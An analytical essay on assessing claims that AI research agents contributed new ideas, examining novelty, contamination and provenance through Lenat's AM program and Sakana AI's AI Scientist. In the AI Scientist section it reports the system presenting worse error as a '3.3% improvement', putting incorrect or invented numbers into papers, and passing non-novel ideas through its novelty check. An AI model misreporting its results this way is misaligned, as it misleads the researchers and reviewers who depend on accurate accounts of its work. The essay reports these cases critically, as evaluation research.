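# Judging claims that AI research agents made conceptual contributions

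## What is claimed when an AI is said to have had a new idea

An AI research agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps of research with limited human direction. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, analyses the output and often drafts the paper. The companies and academic groups that build these agents now credit some of them with discoveries. Sometimes they report that the agent went beyond calculation and came up with the hypothesis, the concept or a better way of putting the question. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Critics answer that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of instruments.

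The argument is much older than language models. Admirers of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, credited it with inventing mathematical concepts. Another early program, BACON, found equations, including some well-known scientific laws, by looking for constant ratios, products and differences in tables of numbers. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, objects that people had already done the hard part, because BACON worked on data that already fitted Kepler's laws of planetary motion. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, values BACON for showing that explicit steps could account for part of how scientists form laws. Collins and King more or less agree on what the program did but differ over what to call it.

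The present disputes depend largely on what "conceptual" means. A conceptual contribution is a new concept, question, framing, hypothesis or explanatory idea. A new measurement, calculation or benchmark score may be valuable, but it is a different kind of contribution.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The AI made a new conceptual contribution" combines five claims: the result is correct, it is new, it matters, it is conceptual, and it came from the AI. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. In an invented example, a company announces that its agent has explained why coral reefs beside seagrass meadows recover faster from bleaching. The proposed explanation is that the seagrass filters out a bacterium that attacks weakened coral, an effect the agent's paper names "borrowed immunity".

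The explanation may be wrong. Perhaps the reefs near seagrass also lie in cooler water, and the difference disappears when a biologist compares reefs at equal temperatures. The idea could still have been original and the machine's own. King asks for independent experiment, observation or proof to show that an idea is correct, and does not accept a review by another language model as a substitute.

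The explanation could also be correct but old, if, say, a student in Lisbon had proposed the same mechanism in a 1994 thesis and called it "meadow shelter". The thesis would be prior art, meaning earlier work that already contains the idea, whether or not the claimant knew of it. The student would have priority, the standing of having been first. If the agent reached the idea without taking it from the thesis, it made a rediscovery. If the thesis was in its training data or turned up in a search, and the paper presents the same idea in different words as new, that is idea plagiarism, even if nobody intended it. Foster's *AI Agents for Science*, a set of lecture slides for a University of Chicago course, gives several reasons to care even about the unintended kind: knowledge needs a traceable source, originators deserve credit, restated ideas inflate the literature, and other researchers waste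 effort on work that somebody has already done. People credited discoveries to the wrong person long before AI, and the same slides cite Stigler's law of eponymy, which holds that no scientific discovery bears the name of its original discoverer.

A correct and unpublished mechanism may also be trivial. If seagrass accounts for one per cent of the difference in recovery, no biologist or reef manager will do anything differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers this problem on a larger scale, where a separate "AI mathematics" follows what the AI finds interesting and produces results that people may already know or not care about.

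Now suppose that biologists already accept the bacterial explanation, and the agent combines records from forty more reefs to estimate the effect more precisely. The result is correct, new, useful and the agent's own work, but it is a measurement. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) offers one way to separate such work from discovery. It writes an ordinary task as Q = (P, R, G, T, V), where P is the problem, R its representation (the variables and terms used to state it), G the objective, T the available tools and V the evaluator that decides whether an answer is acceptable. A system that receives all five and returns an answer has solved a task, even if the task was very hard or the solution is novel. Discovery, in the paper's sense, begins when the problem, the representation and the means of validation can themselves change. By that test, an agent that received only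 recovery rates and water temperatures and introduced bacteria unprompted made a conceptual contribution. The line is not sharp, since many good hypotheses use only the variables already given.

The last failure is the hardest to detect from outside. The biologist who set the agent going may have typed, "Could the seagrass be removing something harmful from the water?" If so, the agent did weeks of competent work on a person's idea. This is contamination: the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model through training data, prompts, search or rumour. Only provenance, the record of where each part of a result came from, would reveal it. The record also bears on autonomy, the share of the intellectual work that the system did without human choice or correction. As King points out, supplying the decisive insight is a far more significant intervention than replacing a bottle of reagent.

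Some philosophers hold that present AI systems cannot discover anything, because a discoverer must have capacities such as competence, awareness of its own reasoning or general understanding. Duede and Friedman describe this "Cognitivist" position in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, but reject it and defend an account of discovery that does not require those capacities. The disagreement is about who deserves the title of discoverer, and resolving it would not settle whether the seagrass idea first appeared in the biologist's prompt or in the agent's output.

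Other writers divide the claim in similar ways. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) says scientific quality requires novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. It judges autonomy separately because readers easily mistake a polished paper for evidence that the system worked alone. King likewise separates correctness, novelty, significance and autonomy. Both treat the question of whether a contribution is conceptual as part of novelty, which is a weakness because a new number and a new explanation can then earn the same credit.

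### New to its maker or new to history

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, however many others had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still done something imaginative. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her, encouraging figures of speech and dropping one or more of the key ideas into the conversation.

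We can credit the girl with a new idea because we know she had not read *Macbeth*. Contamination makes this condition hard to meet for language models. A model trained on a large part of the written record has very probably been exposed to the play, criticism of it, and many texts that echo it. So even the modest claim that an idea was new to the model needs evidence about what the model had been exposed to, which outsiders seldom have. The two senses of "new" also support different conclusions. If a model rediscovers a known idea without having been exposed to it, that is good evidence of ability, though it doesn't establish priority. When a historically new idea grew from a researcher's hint, the team can claim priority, but the result may be only weak evidence of what the model can do.

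Newness also comes in degrees. Foster lists lexical novelty (new wording), methodological novelty (a new combination of existing ideas), conceptual novelty (a new hypothesis or explanatory framework) and scientific novelty (new knowledge that experiment has confirmed). Renaming "meadow shelter" as "borrowed immunity" is lexical. Applying a technique for tracking hospital infections to reef water is methodological. The bacterial explanation would be conceptual if nobody had proposed it before. The fourth level fits poorly with the others because it also requires the idea to be correct, and a new idea can be wrong. Benchmarks draw the boundary differently. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) counts a claim as novel if it adds a new object, relation, quantitative result or limit of applicability to the literature published before a fixed date, so a high novelty score does not necessarily indicate a new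 concept.

Recombining published findings can produce a new idea, so the common objection that language models only recombine what they have read does not rule out a conceptual contribution. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one body of papers tied Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to thick blood and clumping platelets, while another reported that fish oil reduced both. His hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's was new because nobody had connected the two literatures, although both findings were already published. King, who retells the case, would ask whether a system that proposed such a link made a non-trivial causal contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do.

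Collins sets a higher standard. He grants that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, including discoveries that no human could make. But he holds that frontier science also needs a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that an AI outside that community cannot take part. This is a persuasive description of the deepest changes in science, but it seems too strict as a test of conceptual contribution, since Swanson's hypothesis needed no new words.

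Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style of thought, and transforming that style so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. In a comment on her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Alan Bundy used rugby to question the distinction between exploring and transforming. A team that finds a new tactic explores what the rules allow, while a governing board that rewrites the rules transforms the game. But the board is also exploring a higher-level space of possible rule changes. Bundy argued that if a programmer built that higher space for a computer, the programmer did the hard part. Judging a claim that an AI transformed a field therefore requires knowing how much of the work people had already done.

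### Why framings are harder to judge than proofs

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and another laboratory can repeat a measurement. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where verification takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A new framing is even harder to verify. No instrument can determine whether reef disease should be treated as a problem of water quality. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, faced this difficulty while building a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. Their software can confirm that the required files exist and that parts of the argument are consistent, but it cannot certify that the work is correct or novel. They know of no single automatic score for the value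 of research.

Rewording makes new ideas harder to identify. A reader can match two proofs of the same theorem by the statement they share, but two framings of the same idea may use different vocabulary, and a search for "borrowed immunity" will not find "meadow shelter". Two proposals may also use the same terms and mean different things. Novelty checks, which are often automated, search earlier work to decide whether an idea is new. They have to recognize reworded ideas without treating shared terms as proof of a shared idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that even human experts often disagree when they judge a whole proposal. When a check rejects a new idea, it has raised a false alarm.

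The value of a new idea can also be hard to recognise at first. Abdelmoneum and colleagues mention "sleeping beauties", papers whose significance becomes clear only years after publication. In the National Humanities Center essay, Boden warns that a transforming idea can be so shocking that fellow scientists struggle to see its value, and that many arguments about creativity are really disagreements about value. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas resembling their own and valued probability over novelty. Automated judges agreed only weakly with them. The scientists may have been right to be cautious, since most strange ideas fail. Still, a panel with those preferences is poorly suited to spotting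 the rare framing that will look important in ten years.

### What it means that a judge has not seen the idea before

An expert's surprise is weak evidence that an idea is new, although people often rely on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20 of 100 ideas are new, and that a reviewer knows the prior art behind 30 per cent of the other 80. All 20 new ideas will look unfamiliar to the reviewer, but so will 56 of the old ones. An unfamiliar idea then has a 26 per cent chance of being new (20 out of 76), barely above the 20 per cent chance for any idea in the set. A search that finds the prior art behind 90 per cent of the old ideas leaves only 8 of them unidentified, which raises the chance to 71 per cent (20 out of 28).

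Extra reviewers help less if they all read the same journals, and an agent trained across many fields may draw on literature that none of them follows. Blinded comparison, in which judges score ideas without learning whether a person or an AI wrote them, removes prejudice about the author but doesn't fill gaps in the judges' reading. King therefore wants the search for prior art to cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could reach.

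### Known answers and open questions

A retrospective test gives the AI a problem that people have already solved. Reproducing a famous law shows some competence, but the answer may have been in the training data, or the designer of the test may have built it into the set-up. A stricter version limits the system to material from before a certain date and asks it to anticipate what came later. King rates this version higher but warns that indirect contamination is still possible.

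Later information can leak in through search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined the date filters that researchers use to keep such information out of forecasting tests. Even with the filters, 33.2 per cent of pages from Google and 34.5 per cent from DuckDuckGo contained information from after the cutoff, partly because site owners revise old pages.

Later knowledge can also enter through the model's memory, which is harder to prevent. A model may recall an outcome that it appears to predict. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that instructing a model to ignore later knowledge fails because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. The usual contamination tests don't help much either, because they look for signs that a model saw the test material in training, and later knowledge can influence an answer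 indirectly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) concludes that these tests largely miss this influence.

*IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research directions, took careful steps to limit and test for prior exposure to its target papers. The researchers restricted retrieval to papers from before January 1, 2026, then asked five models about ten later papers and found no reliable recall in fifty queries. They do not treat this as proof that every model was unaware of every target paper. That caution seems right, because ten papers is a small sample and a model that cannot describe a paper may still have learned its central idea from a talk or a blog post.

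A prospective test uses a question that nobody has answered. According to King, the testers fix and record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before the result is known, then submit the claim to independent experiment, observation or proof. CASP, a long-running example, compares predictions of protein structure with structures not yet released. Success on a prospective test is stronger evidence than success on a known result, because the system could have recalled the known result from memory. A question may look open only because its answer is in an obscure journal or a colleague's unpublished draft, so a prospective test still needs a search for prior art. It also takes longer, because the testers have to wait for the answer.

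This design suits framings badly because the testers must settle the question in advance, and a good framing often changes the question. A partial remedy is to test what follows from the framing. King expects a proposed mechanism to predict observations beyond those that suggested it, and to identify conditions under which the effect should fail. The seagrass account implies that a reef should lose its advantage if the meadow beside it dies while the water stays equally cool. A team could record that prediction before anyone looks at such a reef. The result would help show whether the idea is correct and perhaps whether it matters, but not whether it is new, because a search could still turn up the Lisbon thesis.

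## The AM program and its disputed mathematical concepts

Unlike retrospective and prospective tests, AM did not start from a question. Douglas Lenat wrote the program at Stanford in 1975, gave it a small amount of set theory, and let it form whatever concepts and conjectures its rules rated as interesting. His thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes the program as a model of one part of mathematical research. A year later, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) made a bolder claim, that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the unique factorization of numbers into primes. Ritchie, who had by then co-written the main critique of AM, recalled in *Learning from am* (Ritchie, 1991) that many readers saw this as a very positive answer to whether computers can make original discoveries.

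### How AM worked

AM began with 115 concepts, among them set, equality, union, deletion and the composition of two operations. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for properties such as its definition, examples, generalizations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. According to *Overview* (1976), a chapter of the thesis, AM did nothing except pick a slot and try to fill it. It created new concepts along the way. While looking for examples of one operation, it might find a special case, which it then stored as a concept with blank slots of its own.

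About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. One was that if objects fail some test ten times as often as they pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. Another was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and a third was to pick out the objects that a function sends to an extreme value, such as the smallest. "Interestingness" in AM was a number that Lenat's rules assigned. The rules put tasks on a list called the agenda and attached reasons to each task. AM combined the ratings of those reasons into a priority, carried out the task with the highest priority, and returned to the list.

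AM stored the definition of each concept as a small program in Lisp. Programs in Lisp are lists, so one program can take another apart, remove or replace a piece, and run the result. AM produced many of its new concepts by editing these definitions to compose two operations, restrict an operation to a narrower set of inputs, or use the same input for both of an operation's arguments. It then ran the edited program to collect examples and checked them for regularities.

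### From sets to prime numbers

*Results* (1976), another chapter of the thesis, lists the tasks in what Lenat thought was perhaps AM's best overall run. The steps that led to the primes began with equality. AM found very few examples of equal structures, so it followed a heuristic to weaken the test. In Lisp, the natural definition of equality for lists is recursive: two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the remainders are equal too. Without the comparison of first elements, the program checks only that both lists run out at the same time, which means they have the same length. AM arrived at this relation, "Same-size", along with "Equal-CARs", which compares only the first elements, and some duds.

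Next came numbers. AM had an operation called Canonize, which takes a loose relation and a strict one and looks for a function f that connects them. For Same-size and Equal, the requirement is

Same-size(x, y) if and only if Equal(f(x), f(y)).

AM's solution amounted to replacing every element with the symbol T. A structure with three elements became a bag (a collection in which repeats count but order doesn't) containing three Ts. The user later renamed the set of all such bags "Numbers".

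AM derived arithmetic from operations on bags. The union of TT and TTT is TTTTT, so bag union restricted to numbers is addition. To multiply, AM replaced each T in one bag with a copy of the other bag and then removed the inner brackets. It also reached multiplication by three other routes, and this coincidence raised the concept's rating.

AM's examples indicated that (xy)z always equals x(yz), so the program redefined multiplication to take a bag of numbers. Inverting that operation gave one that takes x and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is x. For 12, the bags are {12}, {2, 6}, {3, 4} and {2, 2, 3}. AM composed this with a union that pools the bags' contents, and the user renamed the result "Divisors". The program then defined 0-Div, 1-Div, 2-Div and 3-Div, the sets of numbers with no, one, two and three divisors. It found nothing in 0-Div and only the number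 1 in 1-Div, so it lowered the worth of both. It found a good number of examples of 2-Div, the primes, and raised its worth.

Every example of 3-Div was a perfect square whose root was in 2-Div, and AM conjectured that x has two divisors exactly when x² has three. When AM considered only factor bags made up of primes, each number it tried had exactly one. The user named this pattern "The unique factorization theorem", though AM could not prove anything. Relying on examples also led AM to conjecture that numbers whose product is a square must themselves be squares, which is false because 2 × 8 = 16.

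AM held about 300 concepts by the end of a typical run. The thesis estimates that the 185 Lenat had not supplied included 25 winners, 100 acceptable concepts and 60 losers. That falls short of the "hundreds" in the 1977 paper unless the conjectures make up the difference.

### The highly divisible numbers

Primes have the fewest divisors a number above 1 can have. The heuristic about extreme values applies equally to the maximum, and AM also proposed looking at numbers with as many divisors as possible. In the usual definition, such a number has more divisors than any smaller number. The list begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 120. Twelve, for example, has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four.

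The thesis devotes an appendix to these "maximally-divisible numbers" and calls them the major discovery that AM motivated. But the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of them in 1915 under the name "highly composite numbers", so AM had rediscovered them. The different names would have made this harder to spot.

*Overview* is fairly careful about credit. It grants that AM found no "new-to-Mankind" mathematics "purely on its own", but says that AM inspired a couple of bits of new mathematics and reached several notions previously unknown to Lenat. For the highly divisible numbers, this suggests that AM proposed the concept and Lenat, who could prove things, worked out the theory.

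The highly divisible numbers are still the best evidence in AM's favour. Lenat knew about primes, and *Overview* uses them to illustrate the heuristic about extreme values, so it is hard to rule out that he wrote the heuristic with primes in mind. If he had never met the highly divisible numbers, nobody could have tuned the rules to reach them. In Boden's terms, the idea would have been new to both the program and its author, although others had already discovered it.

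### The critique by Ritchie and Hanna

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised researchers across the field for building large, impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs embodied, and used AM as an example. In their introduction (reprinted in Partridge, 1990), they warned that a written theory may not match the program in detail, in which case the program's impressive behaviour makes the theory seem better supported than it is.

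Their detailed complaint was that the thesis did not fully describe the rules and that the program could not have worked quite as written. For instance, they asked how a rule could depend on other attempts having already failed, and where the program kept certain rules. Lenat conceded some sloppiness. The program combined several rules that the thesis printed separately into single large blocks of code, so on one count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that the agenda had worked as reported and that the complexity lay in the rules, which the thesis had not described in enough detail.

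That defence concedes a lot, because AM's theory consisted of its rules. Readers who cannot see exactly what a rule did cannot tell whether it was a general heuristic or was written to produce one famous concept. Canonize is an obvious worry because AM applies it once in the printed list of tasks, and the result is the natural numbers.

Ritchie and Hanna also objected that a human observer had supplied the names and meaning of AM's concepts. The thesis records many of the renamings, such as "Self-Times" to "Squaring". A familiar name reminds readers of everything they know about a subject, but AM's concept of numbers included little of that knowledge. AM never established that, of two different numbers, one must be the larger. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. *Results* itself acknowledges that it describes AM as having "more anthropomorphic qualities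 than it deserves".

Renaming a concept does not change its definition, and AM had raised the worth of 2-Div based on its own examples. *Overview* counts a concept as discovered if AM defined it separately and rated it worth investigating. 2-Div meets that standard, but so would many of the 60 losers, since AM spent time on them too. Someone who already knew number theory had to judge which of the 185 new concepts mattered.

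Besides renaming things, the user gave AM better algorithms for square roots, factoring and divisors, according to the list of tasks. Yet *Results* says that AM received no help from the user during its best run. The help with divisors may have affected the outcome. AM's factor bags contain only numbers greater than 1, so pooling them gives 7 a single divisor, itself, and the primes should have been in 1-Div. They ended up in 2-Div, which would happen if the user's algorithm counted 1 as a divisor. An imprecise definition in print would explain the mismatch equally well. The printed list doesn't show which explanation is right, and this is the kind of obscurity that Ritchie and Hanna had in mind.

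### The reply by Lenat and Brown

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), directly after the critique. In it, they shifted much of the credit for AM's results from its heuristics to Lisp, the language it was written in. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so a short Lisp definition often corresponds to a mathematical idea, and a small edit to it often produces another one. For example, a single deletion from the definition of equality produces Same-size, and with it the idea of length. If the equality test took up two pages of machine instructions, deleting a line at random would almost always produce rubbish.

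Lenat's own experiments from 1976 fit this explanation. In one, he set the worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200 before a run. AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long to reach each. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks on the agenda also slowed it about threefold. AM floundered only when Lenat equalized the starting worths, kept every task however poor, and chose among them all at random, which slowed it at least a hundredfold. The ratings mattered greatly to whether AM made progress in a reasonable time, but the concepts it could reach seem to have depended mostly on what it started with and how it could edit that material.

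When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive as before, so the method was not limited to numbers. But when AM loosened strict equality for lines, angles and triangles, it came up with relations that mathematicians already knew as parallel, similar and congruent.

A later failure is stronger evidence for the reply. AM's performance had declined as it moved away from its starting concepts, apparently because it could not find good new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat tried to have the program discover heuristics the way it had discovered concepts, but this proved much harder because heuristics were long pieces of Lisp code, and editing them seldom gave anything useful. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a successor program with a new language that split each heuristic into many small slots, so that simple edits again gave meaningful variants.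 Lenat had to design this property into EURISKO, whereas AM had it by luck.

Lenat and Brown recognised that their explanation raised the question of "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. If a good representation makes discoveries easy to stumble on, the people who designed it did part of the conceptual work. For AM, those people included the inventors of Lisp. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. One obvious study would have been to run the same heuristics on the same concepts in a less suitable language.

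### What the dispute asks of later claims

One test of such a claim is whether other people can inspect the system. The thesis listed the files to copy for AM, although few people outside Stanford could have copied them. Lenat guarded EURISKO's code much more closely. For some forty years, most people who argued about these programs had only written descriptions and printouts to work from. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame recounts finding both programs in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death, by searching for file names printed in the thesis. seveno4's *EURISKO* now gives instructions for running EURISKO on a revived version of Lisp.

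A program's code does not show what a person typed while the program ran. In 1981 EURISKO won a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space combat, with a fleet based on principles that it had discovered "with some help from its inventor", as Johnson put it. Finding out how much the inventor helped requires inspecting the session logs as well as the code.

Another test is who recognised the output as a concept. Someone could have given a mathematician all 185 of AM's new concepts under the program's own labels, without revealing which ones Lenat had marked as winners. The program would deserve much of the credit for singling out 2-Div if the mathematician picked it because of AM's ratings and conjectures. If the mathematician noticed it only because it resembled the primes, the recognition would have come from their education. The same applies when a modern agent produces a hundred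 hypotheses and a researcher publishes one of them.

The remaining test is how much the builders put in at the start. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a later version of a thesis chapter, considers judging the program by what it produced, the path it took, or the difference between its starting and final concepts. The difference is the most informative, provided the heuristics count as starting material. *Overview* suggests collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries and then running them forwards. A program built that way may reach the concept of prime numbers partly because someone had already studied how people reach it. Lenat could list all 115 starting concepts and the heuristics in appendices. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, so the difference between what it started with and what it produced is much harder to measure.

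## The AI Scientist and papers that passed peer review

AM produced only concepts and conjectures. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in August 2024, also runs experiments, writes papers about them and reviews those papers. In its first announcement, Sakana AI asked whether AI models could "automate the entire process of research itself". In 2025 human reviewers at a machine-learning workshop scored one of the system's papers highly enough for acceptance, and in March 2026 *Nature* published an account of the project. The developers present the workshop result as a milestone for AI in science, but it is much less clear that the result shows an AI contributing an idea.

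### How version 1 worked

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions of the system. Version 1 started from a template, working code that people had written to train a small model on a standard problem. A language model proposed research ideas based on the template, then varied and extended them to build up an archive. Each idea came with a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

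The model then checked the idea's novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and could refine its queries over up to ten rounds. If the model judged the idea too close to existing work, the system discarded it. Otherwise, a coding assistant called Aider edited the template to run up to five experiments, with up to four attempts to repair each one that crashed. Aider then filled in a blank conference paper section by section. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" wrote five reviews of the paper and combined them into a decision to accept or reject it.

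*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), an extended preprint of the *Nature* paper, puts the cost at about $10 to $15 per paper and closely examines one paper the system wrote on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The system proposed splitting the network that removes the noise into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and rated the idea's novelty 8 out of 10. The developers knew of no wide study of this precise idea, and the generated samples improved. But the developers doubted the explanation in the system's paper, because little in the design would make one branch attend to detail. The system's paper also described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The change to the network may well have been new and the system's own, but the explanation, the more conceptual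 part, had little support.

### An independent test of version 1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried version 1 on a problem they chose themselves, which was to make recommendation software use less energy. They wrote a template that trained a simple algorithm on film ratings, and supplied two seed ideas to show the direction they wanted. The system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten more ideas.

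The AI Scientist's novelty check classified all twelve ideas as novel, but at least four were not. Two of the four, micro-batching (training on small groups of examples at a time) and hybrid matrix factorization, were the system's own proposals. The other two, adaptive learning rates and e-fold cross-validation, were seed ideas that the evaluators had supplied knowing that neither was entirely new. Passing the seed ideas counts against the novelty check but is not evidence about the system's inventiveness. Even so, the e-fold error should have been easy to catch, because Semantic Scholar listed papers that used exactly that name. The system's manuscript on the subject cited none of them. Beel and colleagues blame a reliance on keyword matching. They add that the system had flagged some ideas as not novel in earlier trials, so it did not approve everything automatically.

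Five of the twelve experiments (42 per cent) failed because of coding errors. Both seed ideas ran, so all five failures were among the system's own ten ideas. Of the seven papers it completed, four contained incorrect or invented numbers. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used only the first, and the system never reran the standard method it was comparing against. The advantage the paper reported was therefore meaningless.

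These main figures are consistent throughout the evaluation, but two minor ones are not. According to the abstract, each round of coding added 8 per cent to the program, but the detailed counts show this only for the first round, and later rounds added less than 2 per cent. The evaluators also gave the system's reviewer ten human papers, five of which a conference had accepted. They report that it rejected nine, including four of the accepted ones. But they also report that the only paper it did not reject was one that people had rejected, which would mean it rejected all five accepted papers.

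The test covered one field, one dataset and one template, and used a model from May 2024. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that each paper required only about $6 and three and a half hours of human effort.

### What version 2 and the *Nature* paper changed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2, which needs no template. A person gives it a broad topic, and it searches the literature while writing proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, so earlier work can now shape an idea from the start. However, this step no longer ends in a separate verdict on novelty, so *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* had to add one before testing it.

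The experiments also became less linear. Version 2 works through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see which ones matter. At each stage it runs several variants of the code in parallel. It marks a variant as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds problems in the charts. It then tries to repair some buggy variants and improve the better working ones. A language model picks the best variant to start the next stage.

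The *Nature* paper brought both versions together and claimed progress, because papers scored higher when the system used newer language models or ran more experiments. The scores came from the Automated Reviewer, which according to Sakana AI "matches human performance". On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66 per cent, the same as the human figure. But it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers. It also does not search the literature. The higher scores may reflect better experiments and writing, but they are poor evidence that the ideas became more original.

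### The workshop test

To have human reviewers judge the system's work, the developers submitted three generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on negative results and other disappointments in deep learning. Its organisers and the conference's leadership consented to the submissions, which were among 43 papers in the pool. Reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI but not which ones, and they could decline to take part.

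People chose the three papers but did not edit them. According to the 2026 preprint by Yamada and colleagues, the team kept one item at each step of the selection, and the first two papers drew on the same pool of 25 ideas.

| Subject of the paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
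| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |

The developers' accounts of this selection differ. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues reported two batches of about twenty ideas each. They said they picked ideas for their fit with the workshop and "potential interest", and manuscripts for "overall coherence and scientific quality". The *Nature* paper lists narrower criteria: fit with the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. The earlier account gives people a larger part in judging the science. People also influenced the pest paper's subject by picking out some practical datasets, changing the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, and selecting an idea that suited the pest images.

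The paper on compositional regularization received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed before submitting, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for such work. Their own reviewers agreed that this paper was good enough for a workshop, but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

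The accepted paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system originally proposed penalising a neural network whenever its internal representations departed from "expected compositional structures", but didn't specify those structures. The experiment used a penalty that was much easier to compute, which discouraged large changes from one symbol's representation to the next as the network read an arithmetic expression. This didn't help, and sometimes it made things worse. All three reviewers wanted a better explanation of why such a penalty should encourage compositionality. That is a serious gap, because the supposed link between small changes and compositionality was the paper's main conceptual step.

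The developers also found that about 57 per cent of the test data overlapped with the training data, and that one chart contradicted the text. The paper was unclear about where the penalty applied. In the code it acted on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol, but the developers warned that readers might think it acted on the network's hidden states, its running memory of the expression. The reviewer who gave the paper its 7 seems to have made this mistake, describing a penalty on the hidden state and calling the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations" interesting, although the system had not tested that idea.

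### Whether acceptance shows a new idea

The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70 per cent chance, like an average submission, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97 per cent (1 − 0.3³). Even if each had only a 30 per cent chance, it would be about two in three. One success in three attempts is therefore weak evidence of the system's usual standard, although the paper's rank suggests that it was not a borderline acceptance.

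Reviewers also often disagree. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 206 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 99. The three workshop reviewers gave similar scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but one chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

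Closer agreement among the reviewers would not show that the paper was original, because they were not really testing for originality. The developers published two of the three reviews. In these, the reviewers recommend the paper for its clear analysis of a failure and its fit with the workshop's theme. Neither reviewer names a similar earlier method or considers whether anyone had already tried the penalty. This is reasonable for a workshop about disappointing results, where a well-known technique that fails in an instructive way is as welcome as a new one. Publication in *Nature* doesn't show originality either, because the journal was judging the system rather than the workshop paper. Its editorial, which The Point reprinted as *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), calls the AI paper's finding "underwhelming" and says that the editors were interested in how the work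 was done.

The developers defend their selection of papers by comparing themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would. They argue that without the filtering, the same papers would have existed among many others, at greater cost. They also point to two rival systems, Carl and Zochi, whose makers had edited text or steered experiments in similar tests.

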